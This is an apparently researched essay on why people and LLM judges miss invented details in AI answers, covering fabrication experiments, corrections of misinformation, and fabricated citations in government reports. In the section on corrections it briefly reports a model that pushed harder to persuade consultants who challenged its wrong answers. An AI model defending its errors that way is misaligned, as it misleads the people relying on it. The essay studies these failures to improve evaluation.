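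Another question was how Napoleon's height compared with that of the average man of his time. In the genuine answer, he was about 5 feet 6.5 inches tall, slightly below average. In the minor fabrication, he was 5 feet 4 inches and "notably shorter" than average. This changed both a detail, his height, and the gist, how he compared with the average man. Many people already believe that Napoleon was unusually short, so readers may have accepted this answer because it matched their belief.

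The researchers' screening probably made such cases more common. They kept a question only if two language models agreed that the genuine answer didn't follow from either fabricated one. This is a sensible way to make sure that a fabricated answer is wrong, but a strict check would also throw out a question if a fabricated answer kept everything in the genuine one and added an invented study, because the genuine answer would still follow from it. An answer that swaps a true figure for a false one could pass, even with its gist intact.

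The sample answer about tests that reward guessing would fail the check because it adds an invented trial with 212 students to a correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that readers accept many false AI answers, but it largely leaves out correct answers with false details added.

### A correct verdict with an invented detail

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) separated the conclusion from the details. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning and final verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or inserted a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

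Participants first answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. They reported an error in 66 percent of the texts with an invented detail, 69 percent of those with a contradiction and 39 percent of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5 percent of the texts that had none. This is good evidence that readers can notice invented details, at least when they can check them against something.

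People who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors, although the correlation was modest (r = −0.29). It doesn't show that agreement made them less careful, since finding an error is also a reason to agree less. A comparison in the paper's appendix is more informative, because there the researchers determined whether the verdict was correct:

| Verdict | Reported an error in sound reasoning | Reported an error when a detail was invented | Reported no error when a detail was invented |
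|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4% | 51% | 49% |
| Incorrect | 27% | 78% | 22% |

A verdict counted as correct if it matched the label in the collection the scenarios came from. Participants mostly agreed with those labels. When the reasoning was sound, their average agreement was 5.86 for correct verdicts and 2.54 for incorrect ones.

A correct verdict raised the share of invented details that readers did not flag from 22 to 49 percent, as we would expect if a true gist lends credibility to a false detail. But it also cut false alarms from 27 to 4 percent. Readers may have found the invented detail harder to notice, or they may have noticed it just as often but been less inclined to flag it.

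The data allow both readings. Suppose people report an error for two independent reasons. They may dislike something else about the text, such as its verdict, with probability *F*, or they may notice the invented detail, with probability *D*. The share who report an error, *H*, is then

$$H = F + (1-F)\,D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{H-F}{1-F}$$

With the figures above, *D* is 49 percent for correct verdicts and 70 percent for incorrect ones, so on this model a correct verdict makes an invented detail harder to notice.

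Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgments, assumes instead that each reader has a single sense of how wrong a text feels and reports an error when that feeling passes a threshold. The ability to tell flawed texts from sound ones is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. This gives 1.78 for correct verdicts and 1.39 for incorrect ones. With about 100 readers in each group, the difference could easily be chance. On this model, people who saw a correct verdict were no worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, but they needed a stronger feeling that something was wrong before they reported it.

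The two-reasons model has some support. Reasoning that leads to an incorrect verdict arguably contains a logical error even if nobody has tampered with it, so some of the 27 percent may have had a good reason to object. To find out whether they did, the researchers would have needed to ask people where the error was, not just for a yes-or-no answer.

If a correct verdict makes invented details harder to notice, readers need help finding them. But if it only raises how much doubt readers need before they report a detail, it might be enough to tell them that small doubts are worth reporting.

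Park's readers also agreed less with a correct verdict, and trusted the system less, when the reasoning contained an invented detail than when it was sound. Average agreement fell from 5.86 to 4.68, and trust fell from 4.45 to 3.02. In Ding and Ge's experiment with news items, by contrast, a false detail barely changed credibility. Many of Park's readers evidently noticed the invented detail and held it against the answer.

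People who reported no error in the flawed texts trusted them almost as much as sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. People who reported an error gave an average rating of 1.99. Park and colleagues didn't control who noticed an error, so part of this gap may exist because more trusting people look less carefully.

Readers of ordinary AI answers probably catch fewer inventions than these participants did. The participants could compare each detail with the picture, and the first question prompted them to consider whether there was an error. Someone who reads about a trial with 212 students has nothing to compare that detail with, and usually nobody prompts them to look for an error. It is also unclear how far findings about moral verdicts apply to factual claims. People can agree with a verdict because they share its values, but they need some knowledge of the subject to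 recognise that a factual gist is true.

### Confident wording

The same experiment varied the tone of the reasoning. Some texts used confident words such as "definitely" and "without doubt", others hedged with "might" and "perhaps", and the rest were neutral. People reported errors in 40.5 percent of the confident texts, 47 percent of the neutral ones and 50.4 percent of the hedged ones. Tone did not significantly affect agreement or trust.

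Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes people scrutinize a text less. They may be right, but these percentages must include the texts without errors, because people reported errors in about 58 percent of the flawed texts alone. A confident tone could therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. As with the correct verdict, people may have become less willing to report errors without becoming worse at noticing them.

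Agreement and trust stayed about the same, so the result doesn't suggest that a confident style makes everything in an answer more credible. If a confident style harms readers, it does so by making them less likely to object.

### Does knowing the subject help?

In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues compared 30 people who had studied medicine or health with 30 who had not. Three people from each group judged each of 500 answers to health questions. GPT-3.5 had written fabricated answers to about three quarters of the questions in the full collection.

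The experts scored 0.70 and the laypeople 0.57 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising flawed answers and recognising sound ones. A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin for each answer would give about 0.47. On real questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, the experts scored 0.57 and the laypeople 0.47, about the same as tossing a coin.

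Some of the experts looked things up on medical websites, so their advantage didn't come from knowledge alone. The paper reports almost perfect agreement between the experts and the answers' intended labels, but it also reports that the experts were right only 59 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the set of questions. Both can't be true of the same judgments and labels, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

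Agarwal and colleagues also told the model to write plausible but incorrect answers, and the gist of these was often false. One answer says that pneumonia is mainly caused by long exposure to cold temperatures and that dairy products can contribute to it. A reader who accepts this is wrong about the main cause of the disease.

The study is still relevant to invented details because it shows how often laypeople can't judge the gist of a health answer. If they accept a detail in such an answer, it may be because they trust the chatbot or have nothing to contradict the detail, rather than because they recognise the gist as true.

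Academic training doesn't guarantee careful reading. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, three members of the research team evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, and two others analysed the evaluations. The evaluators often confused qualities such as correctness, relevance and consistency with one another. They relied more on how well-formed an answer looked as the tasks became denser.

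Some of the questions in the last round were about things that don't exist. Gemini described the outcomes of a fictitious "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels and cited credible sources that covered the summit's supposed topics but not the event. When asked about a fictitious UNESCO charter on AI education, it correctly answered that there was no such charter, but listed changes anyway. The second answer is closer to a true gist with baseless details, and a reader who knew that the charter didn't exist might well have trusted the list more because the answer got that right.

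The study can't show whether anyone accepted invented details. It had only a handful of participants, all from the team that designed it, and each round changed both the questions and the evaluation form. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the evaluators may have grown tired, but the new forms could also have changed how they judged. The study is mainly useful as a source of ideas for larger experiments.

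### A false answer or no answer

Readers may also accept a fabricated answer because the alternative is no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to read 18 answers each, written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers were genuine, some were fabricated and, for most participants, either two or four were refusals.

On five-point scales, people rated fabricated answers about 0.8 points less accurate than genuine ones and about 0.75 points less satisfying. But they rated the two kinds of answer, taken together, nearly two points more satisfying than refusals, and fabricated answers alone roughly a point and a half more satisfying. People evidently valued getting an answer, even of the kind they tended to rate as less accurate.

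Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding that the system had found too little information or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, the increase was small and not significant. People rated the remaining answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused, although they could have taken the refusals as a sign that the system was surer when it did answer.

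People who strongly dislike uncertainty were somewhat worse at telling genuine answers from fabricated ones. They rated genuine answers 0.72 points more accurate than fabricated ones, compared with 0.93 points for people who tolerate uncertainty well.

Participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, which probably made false answers more attractive. Nahar and colleagues also compared complete answers only with complete refusals. They didn't test the natural alternative to an invented detail, which is an answer that gives the gist and leaves the detail out. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether readers would miss the trial with 212 students if the chatbot hadn't mentioned it.

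### What warnings and searches do

The warning in the 2024 experiment, modelled on ChatGPT's own, read "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". A follow-up, *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) by Nahar, Lee and colleagues, tested web searches instead. Its 560 participants each rated nine answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Some saw only the answers, some also saw the top three Google results for the question, and others had to run a search themselves.

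| Condition | Genuine | Minor fabrication | Major fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| 2024: warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| 2025: no search | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| 2025: search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| 2025: own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Encouragingly, the warning lowered people's ratings of fabricated answers without making them more suspicious of genuine ones, but the effect was small. The share of minor fabrications that people called inaccurate rose from 25 to 32 percent, so they still accepted or were unsure about more than two thirds.

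General warnings also did little to reduce the illusory truth effect, and they may do even less in everyday use, where nobody asks readers to rate accuracy.

Search helped more, roughly doubling the gap between the ratings of genuine answers and minor fabrications, from 0.32 points to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches. Minor fabrications still got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, even though the search results contained the correct answer about 91 percent of the time. Many participants seem to have missed the contradiction or decided it wasn't serious.

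Whether people searched for themselves made no significant difference to how they rated fabrications. They rated genuine answers as more credible only when they did their own searches, and those who did were also the most confident in these ratings. The search results were about equally good in both conditions, so Nahar and colleagues suspect that people are wary when an AI system supplies the evidence for its own answer.

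These searches were a limited test of how people check facts. The researchers had already typed the question into the search bar, and participants left the query unchanged 97 percent of the time. About a third of the screenshots required as proof were missing or unusable, so some participants may not have searched properly.

The unchanged queries matter more for invented details than for the answers in this experiment. Searching for the colour of the sun from space will show that a violet sun is false, because the false claim is the answer to the question. Searching for whether the usual tests of AI models reward guessing would probably turn up the paper by Kalai and colleagues and confirm the gist of the sample answer, but the results would neither support nor contradict the detail about the 212 students.

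People's own searches made genuine answers more credible to them, presumably because the results confirmed the answers. A search that confirms the gist of a partly false answer may likewise lead readers to trust the whole answer more, including the invented trial. This experiment didn't test that, since it used the same kind of screening as the 2024 study and will have excluded most answers of this type. To catch the invention, a reader would have to search for the trial itself and treat finding nothing as evidence that it may not exist.

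### What people say about checking

Surveys are more reassuring about readers' habits. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and a majority thought it makes things up at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about whether they check its output, 75 percent said they do at least sometimes, and 13 percent said they always do.

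This is consistent with the experiments. Someone who checks "sometimes" can skip most answers, and checking an answer doesn't mean verifying most of its details. Only 25 percent mentioned comparing the output with other sources, though the true share may be higher because people described their habits in their own words and could easily have left something out. Some of the other checks they described, such as reading for tone and grammar, would not reveal that a study doesn't exist.

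People may also overstate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible. In the experiments, researchers asked participants to judge accuracy and sometimes required them to search, so the results show what readers can do when prompted, but not how often they check on their own. To measure that, researchers would need to observe people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

Eleven percent reported checking when something looked suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they already knew. This catches an obvious error like a neon green sun, but not an invented co-author with an ordinary name. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for a suspicious result may skip checking when the errors are hard to spot. In the experiment on moral verdicts, readers also reported fewer errors when the conclusion was correct, so people who rely on suspicion may check least when the gist is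 right.

Others didn't check because checking would use up the time they had hoped to save. Some checked at first and then stopped. One person wrote that they had become "more trusting of its responses" after using AI for a long time. That trust is justified for details only if they had been checking details.

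## Does correcting a detail work when the gist is true?

Readers miss many invented details, but sometimes an editor or a fact-checker catches one and tells them. The correction may not fully work, because false information often continues to affect people's reasoning after they learn it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In most studies of this effect, researchers withdraw an important claim, such as the cause of an accident. A correction to an AI answer may withdraw only a date or a source and leave the main claim unchanged.

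### The warehouse fire

In 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the experiment that many later studies copy. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe it in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*. Students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message suggested that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but the students who read the correction referred to the flammable materials more often when explaining the fire, by about one and a half standard deviations.

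An earlier experiment with almost the same story shows more clearly what people did. In *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), Johnson and Seifert had 64 students read 13 messages. For two groups, the fifth message reported cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the closet. One group read the correction immediately afterwards, and the other read it near the end. Everyone then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

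| Group | Average mentions of the paint or gas cylinders | Average inferences that fit careless storage |
|---|---|---|
| Never read about them | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Correction in the sixth message | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Correction in the twelfth message | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Correcting the report immediately didn't help, even though people had almost no time to draw conclusions before the correction. This is surprising if their main difficulty is undoing conclusions they have already drawn. Forgetting doesn't explain the result either, since more than 90 percent of people recalled the correction and the pattern was the same without the few who didn't.

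According to Ecker (2021), the correction in the 1994 study had no effect, even though it came from a police investigator. Later studies have mostly found that corrections reduce the false claim's influence but don't eliminate it. Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment and confirmed the original result with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible explanations for each event.

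Another attempt, by Connor Desai and Reimers in 2019, had a less clear outcome. They changed the control group's text to mention the paint and gas cylinders too, but only to say that the closet had not contained them. The two groups referred to these materials equally often. Connor Desai and Reimers took this as continued influence in both groups, since just reading about gas cylinders can suggest an explosion. Laurent and colleagues object that the correction may have worked, and that people who read about a fire may think of flammable materials unprompted.

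### Two explanations

One explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction when they need it. They remember both the false report and its correction, but a question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, while recalling that there were none takes effort. The high recall of the correction in the 1992 experiment doesn't rule this out, because someone can remember the correction when asked whether the messages contained one, yet not think of it when asked about the explosions.

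The other explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in the reader's account of events. Gas cylinders would explain the explosions, but once readers learn that the closet was empty, they no longer have a cause for them. People may prefer a wrong cause to none. In support of this, Johnson and Seifert found in 1994 that the false report had less influence if people received another cause to replace it.

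The two explanations are compatible, and the last result fits both. A new cause fills the gap and also gives people something else to remember when they try to explain the explosions.

### Corrected headlines after a week and a month

The best evidence on correcting a single detail comes from *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025), by Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues. They wrote 48 pairs of headlines that differed in only one detail. One false headline put the rise in gasoline prices in the first half of 2018 at 25 percent instead of the true 15 percent. Another named Virginia instead of California as the largest recipient of federal dollars.

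Participants rated the accuracy of each headline from 1 to 4 and then saw corrections in one of three forms. Some corrections repeated the false detail and labeled it wrong, some gave only the true detail, and some gave the false detail followed by the true one. Participants rated the original headlines again immediately afterward. One group of 351 people rated them once more after a week, and another group of 369 did so after a month.

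All three forms of correction initially lowered belief in the false headlines by at least 0.47 standard deviations. Belief then rose again, but after a month it was still at least 0.2 standard deviations lower than for uncorrected false headlines. The form with both details worked best at both delays. Labelling the false detail as wrong without giving the true one worked about as well at first, but its effect faded more over a month.

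The correction's lasting effect depended a lot on whether people remembered it, as the retrieval explanation predicts. Belief stayed more than one standard deviation below its starting level among people who were certain of the correction both immediately and at the later test. It returned to about where it had started if they were certain at first but not a month later.

However, people rated a headline's accuracy and their memory of its correction on the same screen, so someone who thought a headline sounded false could have inferred that it had been corrected. This probably happened at least sometimes, because after a month people were more likely than before to be certain that they had seen corrections of uncorrected headlines. Showing both details may also have worked better partly because participants saw those corrections for 16 seconds and the others for eight.

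### Is it safe to repeat the false detail?

A correction usually has to mention what it corrects. Since repetition makes statements seem truer, some researchers feared that corrections could strengthen the beliefs they were meant to remove, and advised writers not to repeat falsehoods. The main evidence was an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. After 30 minutes, readers misremembered many of the myths as facts.

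Later experiments have mostly failed to find this. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested people who first heard of a false claim from its correction, the case where harm seemed most likely. In three experiments with 1,718 people in total, some participants saw obscure false claims only in corrected form, marked with a red cross and the word "FALSE" but no explanation. Later, usually after a week, they answered questions that tested whether they relied on the claims. The results varied somewhat between experiments, but overall these participants did not hold stronger misconceptions than people who had never seen the claims or the corrections.

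Wahlheim and colleagues did find some cases where belief rose above its original level, among headlines whose correction people didn't recognise with certainty at either test. But the increase was clearest after corrections that gave only the true detail, so repeating the false one can't be the full explanation. Wahlheim and colleagues suggest that some people mistook these corrections for confirmations because the two looked alike.

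It therefore seems better to say "the trial with 212 students never took place" than to restate the gist without mentioning the trial. Readers may not notice that the trial is missing, and the revised answer gives them no correction to remember.

### When only a detail is withdrawn

Few experiments seem to directly compare correcting a central claim with correcting a minor detail. The two explanations for continued influence predict different results.

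If people keep believing false information to avoid a gap in their understanding, a correction should work well on many invented details. Without the trial, the sample answer's account of why models guess is still complete. The correction would leave a gap only if the reader had relied on the trial as the main reason to believe the claim.

If corrections fail because readers don't recall them, a true gist could make the problem worse. Readers will see the claim that tests reward guessing in sources unrelated to the original answer, and each time they may remember the trial without the correction. A correction to a minor detail may also be easier to forget, because nothing else in the reader's understanding has to change.

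The headline study by Wahlheim and colleagues doesn't settle whether correcting a detail works when the gist is true, because it analysed corrections that keep the gist together with corrections that change it. Correcting the rise in gasoline prices from 25 percent to 15 keeps the gist, since gasoline still became more expensive. Replacing Virginia with California in the headline about federal dollars changes the gist, because the state is the main point. The study's accuracy ratings also can't distinguish someone who has forgotten the correction from someone who remembers that the figure was 15 percent but thinks 25 is close enough.

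To test this directly, researchers could show people the sample answer, then give some a correction about the trial and others a correction about the claim on guessing. A week later, they would ask both groups what evidence there is about how students behave in exams. Mentions of the trial would show whether readers still treated it as evidence.

An invented trial is also harder to correct than a wrong date because it has no correct version to replace it. So the most durable form of correction in the headline study isn't available for many invented sources, unless the person making the correction can find a real study that supports the same point.

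Another option is to discredit the source. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (2024), Ecker, Prike and colleagues gave 292 people invented news articles, including one in which a researcher recommended a drug for menopause symptoms. A gynaecologist then said the claim was false, revealed that the drug's maker had funded the researcher, or did both. Revealing the conflict of interest reduced reliance on the claim, but correcting the claim reduced it more, and doing both worked best.

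Discrediting an AI as a source could make readers doubt a true gist along with the false detail. It may also not work very well. In a second experiment, pointing out a poor track record was less effective against a media outlet than against a person. Nobody in these experiments read a chatbot's answer, so it is unclear whether a chatbot would be more like the outlet or the person.

A model may defend a detail when a reader challenges it in the chat. The Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to expose a model's mistakes. The more they objected to answers they thought were wrong, the more the model tried to persuade them.

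### Do people mind?

Even when people stop believing a false detail, they may not care that it is false. Langdon, Helgason and colleagues (2024) argue in *It's not literally true, but you get the gist* that people sometimes find it acceptable to spread a claim they recognise as literally false because they think it is true "in spirit".

*The Moral Psychology of Misinformation* (Effron and Helgason, 2022) reviews experiments in which participants read false political claims, such as that guns kill 500 Americans a day, about four times the real number. Half of them imagined how a claim could have been true or might become true. Imagining this didn't reliably change whether they could tell fact from fiction, but it made spreading the false claims seem less unethical. It also made them less willing to punish the speaker and more willing to share the claim.

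Effron and Helgason argue that imagining 500 deaths a day makes the broader message, that guns kill many Americans, seem truer, so the exact number matters less. They suggest asking people to consider whether a claim is precisely true as well as whether its gist is true, but the experiments didn't test this.

Most of these claims were political, and people were more forgiving when a falsehood suited their side. Readers have no such motive to forgive an invented page number in an answer about stroke care. But the answer's gist may actually be true, which gives them a better reason to excuse the false detail than a gist that only seems true.

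People also become more tolerant of a falsehood when they see it repeatedly. Effron and Raj found this with false headlines in *Misinformation and Morality* (2019), which reports experiments with 2,587 people. The effect held whether or not people believed the headlines. Effron and Helgason think repetition dulls the anger people feel at first. Repeating an invented detail in a correction doesn't seem to make people believe it more, but it might make them mind the invention a little less.

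Whether people call a claim false depends partly on why they think someone made it. Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues (2023), in *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true*, gave 509 people 24 short scenarios that included the exact facts. In one, a journalist learned that 463 people had attended a politician's rally but reported 499 or 500. Some participants read that the journalist wanted to inform the public, and others read that the journalist wanted to make the politician look popular.

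The odds that people called a report true were 13 times higher when the source meant to inform than when it meant to deceive. For example, if people called half of the deceptive sources' reports true, they would call 93 percent of the honest sources' reports true. People were also more likely to call a report true if it gave a rounded number, such as 500, than an exact one, such as 499, even though 499 is closer to the actual number, 463. This result is less certain because three smaller preliminary studies didn't find it.

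Handley-Miner and colleagues did not test chatbots, but people may be lenient about a chatbot's errors if they think it is trying to inform them. They may still judge "212 students" more strictly than "about 200", because it doesn't look like an approximation. Intentions seem to matter less for how much a false claim continues to influence people after it is corrected. Ecker, Prike and colleagues cite a study in which corrections worked equally well whether they described the falsehood as a deliberate deception or an accident.

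### "The substance of the report"

Authors have publicly defended their work on the grounds that its gist is true. In May 2025, a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on childhood illness. According to PolitiFact, at least seven of its citations were faulty. Four were to papers that don't exist, and three misstated what real papers had found. PolitiFact said generative AI was the likely cause. When asked whether the commission had used AI, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, referred the question to the health department.

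Leavitt blamed "formatting issues" and said that this "does not negate the substance of the report", NOTUS reported in *The White House Blames 'Formatting Issues' for the MAHA Report's Citation Problems*. After a revised version of the commission's report was online, health department spokesperson Emily Hilliard said that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same", according to EHN's *White House quietly updates MAHA report that included non-existent study citations*.

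This defence has some merit. The report cited hundreds of studies, according to PBS News, so seven faulty citations are a small share of the total. A claim about children's health can also be true even if the paper cited for it doesn't exist, because other papers may support it.

But some of the errors affected the substance. Fortune (2025) reported that Mariana Figueiro, whose research the report cited, said the report's conclusions were inaccurate and that her study had tested college students, not children, which is a serious mistake in a report about children. The revised version replaced the invented references with real ones, but EHN notes that it is unclear whether these support the claims. If authors choose references after reaching a conclusion, those references don't show that evidence led them to it.

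After errors came to light in its 2025 report for the Australian government, the consulting firm Deloitte also maintained that the substance of its work stood. Compliance Week's *All Deloitte articles* describes "hallucinatory" citations in the AI-assisted report. The defence is more plausible here, at least in principle. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), Deloitte had spent about six months checking an IT system against the policies and rules it was supposed to follow. A finding about how the software behaves can rest on that examination without support from an academic paper.

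Readers still have to trust that Deloitte examined the system more carefully than it checked its references. In February 2026, the department replaced the 26 September 2025 version with another "to address identified corrections".

The earlier worked example shows when the defence is reasonable. Half of its sources were reliable, with 95 percent of gists and 90 percent of details right, and half were not, with 50 and 20 percent. Before learning anything else, a reader should think the gist 72.5 percent likely to be right. After finding one wrong detail, the reader should give the source only this probability of being reliable:

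$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{detail wrong}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.11$$

The probability that the gist is right then falls to

$$0.11 \times 0.95 + 0.89 \times 0.5 \approx 0.55$$

An invented detail is a good reason to doubt the substance of a report if readers have only the author's word for it, but matters much less if they can confirm the substance independently. If a source gets 95 percent of its gists right however bad its details are, finding an invented detail leaves the probability that the gist is right at 95 percent. By this reasoning, "the substance stands" can be a better defence of a chatbot's answer than of a person's report, if the chatbot is that reliable on main claims.

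The defence is weakest for quotations. An invented quotation attributes words to a real person who never said them, even if that person agrees with the point. In 2026, according to Axios, the technology reporter Benj Edwards lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI had made up.

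## How often do human raters miss invented details?

In most of the experiments so far, people read one AI answer and judged whether it was accurate. Raters who produce preference data instead choose between two answers or score both. An invented detail affects their choice only if they notice it and think it matters more than the other differences between the answers.

### Eighty-three seconds for two answers

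For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo paid crowdworkers £0.30 to read two answers and give each an overall score from 1 to 5. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than about 83 seconds on each pair.

Suppose each of the two answers contains 12 details. Looking up all 24 at 30 seconds each would take 12 minutes, and the rater's pay would drop to £1.50 an hour. Nothing else in the task takes nearly as long, since the rater can tell whether an answer is clear, complete and on topic just by reading it. Thirty seconds is also optimistic for an obscure detail. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked claims in people's conversations with AI models and allowed themselves up to 30 minutes per claim.

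Raters may not think checking is their job. Hosking's instructions for the overall score told them to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine they had asked the question themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that rating tasks force people to give answers they might not otherwise give, and that time pressure encourages snap judgments. They mainly discuss questions about values, but a rater who can't tell which of two dates is right is in a similar position.

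Paying raters more may not help much. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had already assigned. They showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them work, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

### One to three wrong details

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how often raters prefer an answer with false details to a more accurate one. They took 100 questions that call for a long factual answer and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write two similar answers to each, most about five sentences long. They then edited one answer in each pair by hand to add one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, while trying not to change the style. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer. Three people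 without special expertise then compared all 100 pairs.

One question was about the architectural inspiration for the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Both answers correctly name the Romanesque style, but one gives the tower nine storeys and the other correctly gives it eight. The nine-storey answer is much closer to a true gist with a false detail than the violet sun in Nahar's experiment, where the false detail was the main claim.

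The raters called 18 percent of the comparisons a tie. When they did choose, they picked the sounder answer 76.8 percent of the time. As shares of all judgments, that gives:

| Judgment | Share of all judgments |
|---|---|
| Preferred the sounder answer | 63% |
| Called it a tie | 18% |
| Preferred the answer with planted errors | 19% |

Nearly one judgment in five was therefore wrong. But the raters must have missed the errors more often than that, because some of the correct judgments were lucky guesses.

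We can estimate how many. Assume that anyone who notices an error picks the other answer, and that anyone who doesn't either calls a tie or is equally likely to prefer either answer. There should then be as many lucky choices as wrong ones, and the share of judgments in which the rater noticed an error is

$$D = 0.63 - 0.19 = 0.44$$

On these assumptions, raters missed every planted error in about 56 percent of their judgments. They missed an even larger share of individual errors, since some answers had more than one. If every flawed answer had two and raters noticed each independently with probability *d*, then

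$$1-(1-d)^2 = 0.44, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \approx 0.25$$

and they caught only about a quarter of the errors.

Some raters may have noticed that nine storeys was wrong but still preferred that answer because it explained the architecture better. The calculation counts them as having missed the error, so the true rate of noticing could be higher than 44 percent. Whether or not they noticed, the data contain the same preference for the flawed answer.

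Invented details are probably harder to catch in ordinary rating. Here the same model wrote both answers, so they differed in little else, whereas answers from different models can differ a lot in length, tone and layout. Unlike someone reading a single answer, these raters could also use contradictions as a clue, because if one answer gives a building eight storeys and the other gives it nine, at least one of them is wrong.

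Findeis and colleagues didn't include pairs in which the main claim was false, so their experiment can't show whether a correct gist made the planted errors harder to notice. It does show that raters often fail to penalise false details in answers that are otherwise sound.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use an LLM judge because human raters are slow and expensive. Findeis and colleagues gave the same pairs of texts to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with two sets of instructions. Under the simple version, GPT-4o only had to pick the better text. Under the careful version, which was much longer, it had to write its own answer before comparing the two texts.

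They also built a program that checks facts for the judge. It splits each answer into atomic claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. The judge then sees the results before it decides. These are the shares of pairs in which GPT-4o picked the sounder answer:

| Instructions | Without fact-checking | With fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 63% | 81% |
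| Careful | 78% | 80% |

The human figure of 77 percent leaves out ties. If we count each tie as half right, it falls to 72 percent. GPT-4o therefore did worse than the human raters in the condition with simple instructions and no fact-checking, and somewhat better in the other three.

Searching the web helped GPT-4o a lot when its instructions were simple but hardly at all when they were careful. It evidently had much of the knowledge it needed, but used it only when the instructions made it produce its own answer. This is a little like the Moses illusion, in which people overlook a wrong name even though they know the right one. Giving GPT-4o a search tool without the program that breaks the task into steps didn't notably improve its performance.

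Even with the fact-checking program, the judge got about a fifth of the pairs wrong. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, at least on well-documented subjects like the Leaning Tower.

A judge can also detect an error and still prefer the answer that contains it. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), human raters and GPT-4 compared answers with various planted faults. In GPT-4's comparisons, answers with several minor factual errors earned an Elo rating of 1206, while short correct answers earned 1096. That gap means the flawed answers would win about 65 percent of direct comparisons. GPT-4 sometimes preferred answers with major errors to short correct ones, even when it had detected the errors. The crowdworkers gave similar ratings to answers with different amounts of error, which suggests that they did little checking.

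### Raters trusted the wrong style

Hosking and colleagues had earlier studied how much factual errors affect a text's overall score. They used 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts supplied with the tasks. One group of crowdworkers gave overall scores, and another marked whether each text had any of ten faults, such as repetition, irrelevance or a factual error. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most and that factual errors lowered it much less.

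The estimate may understate how much raters care about facts, because it depends on the second group having found the errors. If that group missed most of them, many flawed texts would count as accurate, and the score gap between texts labeled accurate and those labeled inaccurate would shrink.

A further experiment suggests that they did miss most of them. The researchers produced 1,500 new texts and used hidden instructions to vary the style. Some instructions told the model to sound unsure, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, and others told it to sound authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the faults as before, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 texts themselves. These are the shares of texts in which each group reported a factual error, leaving out refusals:

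| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in texts written without a style instruction, and less than a tenth as often in assertive texts. The crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia.

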